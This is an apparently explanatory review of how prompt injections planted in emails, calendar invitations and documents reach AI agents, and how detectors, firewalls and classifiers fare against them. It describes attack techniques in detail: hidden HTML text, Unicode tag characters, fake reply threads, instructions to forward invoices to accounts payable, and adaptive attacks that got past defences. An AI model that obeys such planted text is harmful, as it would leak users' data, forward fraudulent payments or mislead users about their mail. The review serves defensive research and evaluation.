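# Detecting indirect prompt injection in emails, calendar entries and files read by AI agents

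## Direct and indirect prompt injection, and how a detector is scored

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the attack works if the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, those from its user or developer. The term dates from 2022. The problem has become more serious with AI agents, which read a lot of text that their users did not write and can act on it.

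Detection is one of several defences. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material, or keep that material away from the component that plans actions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) points out that detectors are the easiest of these to adopt because they require no change to the agent or the model.

### How outside text reaches the model

An agent is an LLM with access to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, list calendar events, open a file, send a message or make a payment. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model replies with a tool call, the surrounding software runs it, and the text it returns (the tool output) is added to the context, which is everything the model processes before its next step. This repeats until the task is done. The test tasks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can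 take up to 18 calls.

After a few tool calls, the context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's own earlier output, and whatever the tools returned. Software joins all of this into one string and splits it into tokens, the word fragments on which an LLM operates. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) writes the simplest case as $p \| d$, a prompt $p$ with some data $d$ appended to it. The model computes its response from the combined string, and nothing in that operation marks an instruction in $d$ as different from the instructions in $p$.

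Developers use special role tags to mark whether text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The model is supposed to use tool text as information but never follow instructions in it. However, the tags are in the same token sequence as all the other text, and the model respects them only out of learned habit. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models internally represent text written in the style of a user message much like a real user message, even when it is tagged as tool output.

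Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. If so, prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Detection is hard for the same reason. The model's architecture does not separate data from instructions, so a detector has to infer the difference from wording or behaviour.

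### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, someone types the hostile instructions to the model, typically a user trying to override the developer's system prompt. This overlaps with jailbreaking, the attempt to get forbidden content out of a model. But Jacob and colleagues note that an injection subverts the application's intended task and need not ask for anything that the model's safety training would rule out.

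Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that an application will later retrieve, such as a web page, a code repository or an email sent to the victim, without taking part in the conversation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, distinguish the two types by the user's role, which is attacker in a direct injection and victim in an indirect one.

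An indirect injection can arrive through a calendar entry. Suppose a user receives an invitation to a project review with a plausible title and time, but one line of the description contains an instruction for an AI assistant. Nothing happens until the next morning, when the user asks the assistant what is on today. The model calls the calendar tool, which returns the day's events as structured text, including their descriptions, so the attacker's line enters the context along with the user's question. The model may only summarise the day, or it may also follow the attacker's instruction. The user did nothing unusual, and the attacker controlled only one text field, with no access to the user's request, the agent or any detector.

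Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants, using invitations, emails and shared documents. Some of the attacks deleted calendar events, leaked emails or switched on home appliances. Google responded with several layers of defence, including extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions.

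Detectors can act at different points on this route. An *artifact check* examines the invitation's fields, metadata and any hidden text, and can run before the user has asked anything. A *text filter* scores the calendar tool's output for injected instructions before the agent reads it. If the score is too high, the software drops the output or stops the task and asks a person. An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an injection; some judges also receive the user's request. An *action verifier* compares what the agent plans or does with what the user asked for. For example, a request to list today's meetings gives the agent no reason to send an email. Other detectors use the model's internal activity while it processes the text.

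### An injection that is present and an attack that succeeds

The invitation contains an injection whether or not the model follows it, but the attack succeeds only if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, call these "distinct events", and researchers use different procedures to establish each one.

To determine whether a tool output contains an injection, Liu runs the correct sequence of tool calls for a task twice without an LLM, once in a clean environment and once with an attack planted in it. Any output that differs between the two runs contains injected text. An exact search for the attack string would be simpler, but it would miss some injections because the software re-wraps long lines when it formats an output. To determine whether an attack succeeded, Debenedetti and colleagues let the agent run, then use a short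 program to inspect the mailbox, calendar or bank account afterward. They didn't use an LLM for this because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the evaluator too.

The two counts can differ widely. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, assembled recorded AgentDojo runs of five older models. In the attacked runs they kept, the attacker succeeded in 2,294 and failed in 4,987. An ideal detector of successful attacks would flag only the 2,294, while an ideal detector of injected text would flag nearly all 7,281. The ratio should not be assumed to hold for other agents, since 81% of the successful attacks were against a single 2024 version of GPT-4o.

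A text filter runs before the model responds, so it can only judge whether an injection is present. An injection that gets past the filter has not yet had any effect. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for filters, Shire and Kim (2026) count an attack as successful once the filter passes it, but they state explicitly that the model may still not comply.

Action verifiers mostly detect injections that have succeeded. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that Abbasi and colleagues tested, receives the user's request and the agent's tool calls but never the retrieved text, so it has nothing to flag when the agent ignores an injection. A verifier can also raise an alarm partway through an attack. In the data-theft cases in *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the agent must first fetch private data and then send it out, so an alarm at the fetching step comes before the attacker has gained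 anything. Some attacks aim only to change how the agent words its answer, and a monitor of tool calls cannot detect them because they can succeed without any tool call.

When comparing published scores, it matters whether a detector is expected to flag injections that the agent resisted. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a detector on logs of agents' actions and gave resisted injections their own label, so an alarm on one counts as a false alarm. If a text filter flags the same injection, that counts as a correct detection. Gupta and Tembey address this by scoring each detector separately on successful and unsuccessful attacks, with the same 1,000 harmless inputs for both scores.

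### Error rates and thresholds

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen injected item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every injected item scores higher than every harmless one.

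A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no injections at a low FPR. For example, a detector might score 5% of harmless items above every injection and the other 95% below every injection. Its AUROC would be 0.95. But any threshold high enough to keep the FPR at 1% would be above the scores of all the injections, so the detector would miss them all.

TPR at 1% FPR exposes this. It is the share of injections caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless items raise an alarm. Liu uses it because an agent's filter screens every tool output, and nearly all of those are harmless. Liu's calculation still slightly overstates detection because it sets the threshold on the same harmless items used in the test, whereas a deployed detector would need a threshold fixed in advance. Jacob and colleagues use a stricter FPR limit of 0.1%.

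When injections are rare, even a low FPR can make most alarms false. If 10 of 10,000 tool outputs contain an injection, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% catches 8 of the 10. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real at the same TPR, the FPR would have to drop to about 0.08%.

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of items that contain an injection, then

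$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Precision depends heavily on how common injections are, while TPR and FPR do not, provided the items themselves stay similar. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), Axelsson established this result for computer intrusion detection, and Yang and colleagues later measured its effect at a working security centre, where 0.01% of the 24,000 to 134,000 daily alerts corresponded to true attacks.

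Test sets for injection detectors usually contain a higher share of attacks than agents meet in real use. In the eleven evaluations of agent-trace detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples. When they recalculated for a 2% attack rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Shire and Kim report that a text classifier's precision fell from 0.893 at nine harmless inputs per injection to 0.070 at 999.

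False alarms also add up within a task, so the FPR per output understates how often a user's task is blocked. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any one of its harmless tool outputs. If alarms were independent, a 1% FPR would block about one in six of the tasks that need 18 calls. This is only a rough estimate, because real alarms are probably not independent: a detector that flags one calendar listing will tend to flag the next.

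### Attack success rate and utility

TPR and FPR measure a detector on its own, while attack success rate (ASR) and utility measure the agent together with any defences around it. ASR is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility with and without attacks. Under attack, they count a task only if the agent completes it without harmful side effects.

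The two should be read together, because a filter that dropped every tool output would bring the ASR to zero but make the agent useless. A low ASR is also weak evidence that the detector works, since the model may have resisted the attacks unaided or been incapable of carrying them out. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after they had begun following the injected instructions. The ASR also depends on which runs are counted. Zhan and colleagues report one ASR over all runs and another that excludes runs where the agent's output was malformed, and the difference can be large for an unreliable agent.

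### The benchmarks

Four public benchmarks supply much of the evidence on these detectors.

**AgentDojo** simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack team, and plants attacks in places where outsiders could plausibly write. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 pairings.

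*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces **BIPIA**, a benchmark that plants instructions, drawn from a set of 250, in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming answers. The model answers a question about the content or summarises it, without calling any tools.

**InjecAgent** pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Each case includes a prewritten tool output that contains the attack, so the agent does not have to find the poisoned content itself.

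**τ-bench** (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a simulated retailer and airline, and contains no attacks. Liu uses its tool outputs as harmless examples and creates injected ones by adding InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

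## Checking the email, calendar entry or file itself

Checks on the email, calendar entry or file itself can use information that a text filter rarely receives, such as how the text is styled, which part of the file contains it, and whether the sender has contacted the user before.

### What an outsider can write

The sender of an email controls its subject, body, attachments and display name. The sender can also edit or invent the earlier messages quoted below the new one, so an entire reply chain can be fake. Many emails contain the body twice, once as plain text and once as HTML, and the two versions don't have to match.

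The organiser of a calendar invitation writes its title, location, description and guest list. In an example from *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, the calendar automatically added a malicious invitation before the victim had accepted it, so an agent asked to list the day's events would have read it. An outsider can also write in a document's comments, image descriptions and properties, such as the author's name, as well as in its main text.

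A person and an agent often read different text in the same message. A mail client applies the HTML styling, which can make some words invisible. An agent's mail tool may strip out the markup and return all the words, so the hidden ones look like the rest of the message.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how much this matters. They took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four different formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, and 0.2% on the raw server response. Part of that drop is not resistance, because the longer formats exceeded some models' input limits and 20% to 26% of those runs ended in an error. But the fourth format, a compact snapshot of the rendered page, also had a rate of 1.1%, with errors in only 3.5% of runs. The structure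 probably does help models recognise that a piece of text is out of place. (Markup and field names also affect the scores that text classifiers give.)

Attackers can hide text from people with styling, such as white letters on a white background, tiny fonts, or elements that never appear on the page. They can also put it in parts of a file that programs do not normally show, such as HTML comments and metadata. Other options are to encode the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits, or to write it in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen. One group of these, the tag characters, copies the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks in a form that software can read but people cannot see. Unicode created them to mark the language of a text and then abandoned the idea, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the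 word*.

### Attacks seen in 2026

On 22 October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud that also targeted AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails, which went mostly to financial controllers. They contained invoices for about $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity supplier, fake reply chains, and text made to look as if it came from the target company's chief executive or co-founder. An invisible HTML element also held an instruction, written in tag characters, for an agent to forward the email and its invoice to an accounts-payable address. Forwarding it could move the invoice into the company's payment process even if the controller ignored the email.

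Sublime tried the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an injection and recommended reporting the email.

Two weeks earlier, on 7 October, the security company Barracuda had published an analysis of phishing emails that combined a lure for the human reader with a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the lure was a password-protected attachment. The hidden text could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that a user who had overlooked the email would go back and open it. In another example, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false action item about a supplier's new payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the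 campaign was. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

Proofpoint found criminals selling tools for indirect prompt injection on closed forums, from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. One sample PDF looked like a normal non-disclosure agreement. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, showed no detections because the injected text was the file's only malicious content. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use these techniques regularly or at scale. It speculates that they have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well.

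Most hidden text in malicious email has targeted spam filters rather than AI agents. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported in June that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing were attempts to make AI security tools classify an email as harmless. Some of these contain no instruction. In one case Sublime Security describes, the attacker hid text from a genuine newsletter in a phishing email to make it look more like ordinary mail. A researcher told IT Brew about a few dozen cases of this tactic in a single week, but had not seen it work. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda found over a million phishing emails that used added text to manipulate AI-based filters.

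Sublime Security's product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack on an agent "direct" and an attack on a security filter "indirect". Under the definitions in the previous section, both are indirect because the text arrives in an email that someone else wrote.

### Comparing, normalising and checking the sender

The most direct check compares what a person would see with what the agent would receive. The software renders the message as a mail client would and records the visible text. It then extracts all the text from the underlying file, ideally with the same extractor that the agent's tool uses. Any words that appear only in the extracted text are hidden. The choice of extractor matters because some hidden text may never reach the agent. Proofpoint, for example, thought it debatable whether an agent would process the instruction in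 the sample PDF, given its location in the file.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the visibility of injections on web pages in this way, using an automated browser. They waited 30 seconds for each page to finish loading, located the injection, and checked its size, position, colour and opacity, and whether another element covered it. They counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5, the usual minimum in web accessibility guidelines. A lot of pale but readable text would fail that test. These errors mattered little in the study because the researchers had already confirmed that the text was an injection, but a mail scanner using the same threshold would raise many false alarms. Newsletters also often contain hidden text for innocent reasons, such as controlling the preview line in the inbox.

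Software can delete hidden text before the agent reads the message, without having to judge the sender's intent. The agent usually loses little, since the sender did not mean a person to read those words. Barracuda recommends deleting both hidden elements and invisible characters.

Removing or decoding invisible characters is part of *normalisation*, which converts text to a standard form. This has to happen before any search for suspicious wording, because a phrase written in tag characters doesn't match the same phrase in ordinary letters. A scanner can decode the characters in its own copy to reveal what they spell, and remove them from the copy the agent reads.

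Invisible characters have legitimate uses. Microsoft (2026) wrote a rule to find hidden injections in email by detecting tag characters, but its first version also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them. After Microsoft tuned the rule, hits rose sharply on 9 February 2026. These were finance-themed phishing emails rather than the prompt injections Microsoft was looking for, and they used tag characters to break up the word "funding" and so get past filters. At its height the campaign sent millions of messages each weekday. Other invisible characters affect how letters join in Persian and several Indian scripts, so deleting all invisible characters would damage ordinary messages.

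Sender data is evidence that does not depend on the wording. In the invoice fraud, Sublime's signals included a first-time sender, a financial request from an untrusted address and a fabricated thread, as well as the hidden text and tag characters. Sublime also caught the phishing email with the newsletter text partly because it came from an unfamiliar sender and impersonated a brand. For a calendar entry, the equivalent data are the organiser's address, any earlier contact with the user, and whether the user has accepted the invitation. A calendar tool could leave out unaccepted invitations from strangers, though this would inconvenience users who want help with new invitations.

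A sender's good reputation is weak evidence that an email is safe. Barracuda's sample had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields, came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters based on reputation. Checks for hidden text can also miss an attack if the whole message is visible. Ahmed (2026) describes one such attack, which used a fake email thread, in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*.

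### Searching for known phrases

A scanner can also search the normalised text for phrases typical of injections. This takes little enough computation to run on very large amounts of text, and Khodayari and colleagues used it to estimate how common injections are on the public web. They collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then made variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns. They searched for all 3,963 resulting phrases at once in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses.

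The search produced 27,860 matches, and the researchers confirmed 12,075 (43%) as injections. Many of the rest were in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header (information that a server sends before the page) without inspecting each one. Among the remaining matches, only about 30% were real injections. A phrase scanner on a company's mailboxes would also produce false matches whenever the security team wrote to colleagues about prompt injection.

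Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387 confirmed injections out of 31,206 matches. Reviewers checked some of the matches in groups because many pages repeated the same text in the same place.

In the Common Crawl sample, confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. At that rate, a filter with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% would produce roughly 1,500 false alarms for each injection it caught. An agent doesn't choose pages at random, so it could encounter injections much more or less often.

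Site operators had placed about 80% of these injections, and many were aimed at the programs that collect web text for AI companies. Across all three sources, the largest category was attempts to disrupt a model's output, for example by making it produce random text. Others asserted copyright, protected personal information or tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to steal data. The web sample therefore provides little evidence about attackers who write to a particular person's inbox.

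About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and structured data for search engines. Another 4,608 were in the ordinary elements of a page. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of these injections, most often by giving the text low contrast, covering it with another element or placing it outside the visible area. Only 236 were visible, and most of the others were no longer on the page.

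54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% directly told the model to abandon its task. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these templates first. But the search phrases came from known attacks, many of which use this kind of wording, so the study was unlikely to find subtler injections and cannot show that they are rare.

Keyword search misses instructions that are only implied, worded in new ways, encoded, placed in images or written in languages the list does not cover. In this study it also could not find pages that show an injection only to AI agents, or anything behind a login, which includes nearly all emails and calendars. The researchers call their figures a lower bound. Longer phrase lists would not fully solve the problem for email. The instruction in the October invoice fraud was to forward a message to accounts payable,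 which people ask each other to do every day.

### Passing on only what the task needs

Another approach is to give the agent only the information it needs, which does not require the software to recognise an attack. If the user asks when a meeting starts, software that returns only the start time keeps out any injection in the description, whatever its wording.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, apply this idea to tools in general. Before each tool call, their ParseData module prompts an LLM to state what data it expects, what format the data should have, and what logical limits apply. For example, a date might have to follow a year-month-day pattern, and an age might have to lie between 0 and 120. When the tool returns its output, the LLM extracts only the data that meet these requirements, and the agent never receives the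 rest.

The first module works poorly when the task needs a long piece of free text, such as the body of an email to be summarised. A second module, CheckTool, handles these cases by giving the text to an LLM and checking whether the LLM tries to call a tool. If it does, the software either rejects the text or has the LLM remove the part that triggered the call. Otherwise, the text goes to the agent.

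Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three models. The table shows utility without an attack and attack success rate (ASR) under the most effective of the three attack wordings they tried.

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, both modules | ASR, no defence | ASR, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
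| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The attacks almost never succeeded, but the agents also completed far fewer tasks. With Qwen3-32B, CheckTool caused most of the loss because the model often misclassified normal data as a trigger and removed information that the task needed. That model's utility fell to 42.3% with CheckTool alone, compared with 63.9% with ParseData alone. Giving ParseData the full conversation raised this to 72.2%, but made the other two models perform worse.

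Some attacks can get past both modules. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker can supply a false value in the correct format, such as the wrong email address for a payment to a doctor. The agent then calls the right tool with the wrong recipient. Like other monitors of tool calls, CheckTool also misses injections that only change the wording of a summary, as the hidden text in Barracuda's phishing emails could. In both modules an LLM reads the attacker's text, so a better-designed injection might mislead the parser. The experiments used three fixed attack wordings and did not adapt them to the defence.

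### Firewalls on tool inputs and outputs

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) use an LLM to filter both what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. The tool-input firewall receives the user's request, a description of the tool and the data the agent is about to send, and removes any private information the task does not require. The tool-output firewall receives the user's request and the tool's output, which it rewrites to leave out anything that looks like an injection. It can keep long text, such as the body of an email, which ParseData is not designed to do safely.

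With GPT-4o as the agent, they obtained these results on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Input firewall | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Output firewall | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The output firewall did better alone than in combination, because the input firewall sometimes deleted details that the task needed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the output firewall missed only 0.47% of attacks and had no false positives. But when they reviewed nine harmless tasks in which utility had dropped, they found two where the firewall had removed content that the task needed, which is a little hard to reconcile with having no false positives. They attributed the other seven failures to mistakes by the agent.

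Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-theft attacks to τ-bench, where the output firewall reduced the attack success rate from 56.1% to zero with no loss of utility. On InjecAgent's basic attacks, the rate fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. The paper describes the results across its four benchmarks as perfect security, but 16.3% of attacks still succeeded on the fourth, Agent Security Bench. The paper blames the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless.

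They also have broader objections to the benchmarks. Some AgentDojo injections overwrite information that the user's task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Some of AgentDojo's scoring programs are also too strict. One task requires the agent to send a colleague a summary, and the program checks that the colleague has received exactly one new message, so the agent gets no credit for a correct summary if it also sends a second message. Correcting such problems raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

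More seriously, Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent could also get a perfect utility score by calling every available tool. InjecAgent does not measure utility.

Their last objection is that the standard attacks are too easy to recognise, and they tested this on their own firewall. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they tried an existing AgentDojo attack first and used stronger ones only where it failed. The output firewall stopped all the existing attacks. Injections disguised as ordinary metadata then succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an LLM that revised its attacks over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total ASR of 30%. PromptArmor, a defence that uses an LLM to find and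 delete injected text, had an ASR of 75.5% under the same procedure. The metadata attacks needed no feedback, but the attacking LLM received it after each round and knew how the defence worked, advantages that an outsider who sends a single calendar invitation would not normally have.

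## Why detectors built for typed prompts miss instructions inside documents

The firewalls described above call a large model for every tool output. A cheaper filter is a small classifier that returns the probability that a text is an attack, and several companies publish such classifiers for anyone to download. Their accuracy figures often come from standalone prompts like those people type to a chatbot, but an agent needs a filter that works on emails and files.

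### Carrying a threshold from prompts to documents

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors: Protect AI's ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold so that 1% of 399 harmless typed prompts triggered an alarm. The thresholds were very low (0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, on a scale where 1 means a certain attack). Biswas then applied them unchanged to other kinds of input.

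The documents were emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark, each with one injected instruction at the end. In 60, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation. In the other 150, it only changed the form of the answer, for example by telling the model to translate it, encode it or put it into emoji. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and, in the last row, the share of harmless documents it flagged.

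| Input | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Direct injections, missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Documents with a harmful instruction, missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Documents with a behaviour-changing instruction, missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Harmless documents, flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

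All three detectors did well on jailbreaks but missed more than half of the direct injections, so placing instructions inside documents is only part of the reason they fail.

The miss rates for documents look better than they should because the false positive rate was no longer 1%. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 31% of the documents with a behaviour-changing instruction but 40% of the harmless ones, so an alarm from it was slight evidence that a document was safe. Its AUROC on this comparison was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged injected and harmless documents at almost the same rate, 3.3% and 2.7%. The larger version did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.63.

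Changing the detectors' thresholds would not solve this. When Biswas reset them to flag 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99% of the behaviour-changing instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96%, and the smaller one missed them all. The larger Prompt Guard 2 still caught about a third of the harmful instructions, the best result of any detector under this stricter test.

Many of the missed injections worked. Biswas asked two small open models to summarize the injected documents. Qwen2.5-7B followed the injected instruction in 41% of cases and Qwen2.5-3B in 43%. The attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught, so the detectors were not missing only weak attacks. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed nearly all of them.

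The experiment has some limits. All the documents came from one benchmark, the injected instruction was always at the end, and the median input was 19 tokens, far shorter than most business emails. The group with harmful instructions was also small, so the 95% confidence interval on the larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate is wide, from 12% to 33%.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar gap on a collection of 105,000 texts. ProtectAI-v2 caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but only 8.0% of indirect injections, and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 had a smaller gap, catching 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections, and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. A classifier from the company Deepset caught almost every indirect injection but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. These results are only partly independent confirmation, because more than half of Fomin's indirect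 injections also came from BIPIA.

Biswas found that many of BIPIA's injected instructions are ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, and that the detectors gave documents containing them about the same scores as clean documents. Biswas decided that a detector was arguably right to pass these requests and removed them. If Fomin's set includes them, the 8.0% partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as an attack.

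### The wording and the surrounding text

To find out why the detectors failed, Biswas varied two things separately: whether the instruction was harmful or harmless in its wording, and whether it stood alone or inside a document. A harmless-worded instruction inside a document is still an injection, because it makes the model do something its user did not ask for. These are the mean scores:

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
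|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised indirect injection would give a higher score to an instruction inside a document, where it does not belong, than to the same instruction alone. ProtectAI-v2 did the opposite: its mean score for harmless-worded instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070. Prompt Guard 2 scored them near zero in both forms. (A low mean does not imply that every one was a miss, since the thresholds are also near zero and a few high scores can pull up a mean.)

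Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content, not to the presence of an instruction that someone has placed in a document. That fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 well but the other two detectors less well. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 scored harmful and harmless instructions almost equally when they stood alone, and ProtectAI-v2 gave the harmless ones the higher score.

Prompt Guard 2 scores low partly because of how it defines malicious text. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the classifier labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, including text that a model might follow unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Under Prompt Guard 2's definition, a line in an email asking for the answer in French is harmless because it doesn't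 explicitly override anything. Meta reports that the larger version catches 97.5% of direct jailbreaks, the attacks it was built to detect, at a 1% false positive rate.

Prompt Guard 2 can also work on retrieved text if the wording is explicit enough. Meta reports that it prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo with a 3% loss of utility, compared with 22.2% for ProtectAI-v2. The standard attacks in such benchmarks are easy to recognise, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues have pointed out.

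ProtectAI-v2's score drops for a different reason: the content of the text around the instruction affects it. To test whether extra length alone could explain the drop, Biswas surrounded the same harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent, harmless document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's mean score was 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding. Prompt Guard 2's score stayed near zero throughout.

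Surrounding text can raise scores on harmless inputs too. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts about security and similar topics and wrapped them in JSON, a structured format that many tools return, padded them with other text, or put an official-looking prefix in front. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 45% of the altered prompts, compared with 22% of the larger set they came from. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33% and 15%, respectively. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier errs in one direction on tool outputs. The effect depends on the format and on whether the classifier's training data included similar text.

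The model cards are an imperfect guide to which attacks these detectors catch. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says the classifier does not detect jailbreaks, but in Biswas's test the classifier caught 86% of them and, despite its name, did far worse on prompt injections.

### Low scores and calibration

Software that uses a detector may treat a very low score as evidence that the text is safe. To measure how misleading this is, Biswas defines the *severity* of a detector's misses. If $p_i$ is the score of item $i$, $t$ is the threshold, and $M$ is the set of attacks with $p_i < t$, then

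$$S = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i)$$

An $S$ near 1 means the missed attacks scored near 0. $S$ was at least 0.99 in every case with enough misses to calculate it, even though the miss rates varied widely.

This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a missed attack has a score below $t$ by definition, so $S$ cannot fall below $1 - t$. With a threshold of 0.004, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a minimum possible severity of 0.996, and its severity on documents was 0.998. The measure is more informative for ProtectAI-v2, whose severity on documents was at least 0.993, compared with a minimum possible value of 0.972.

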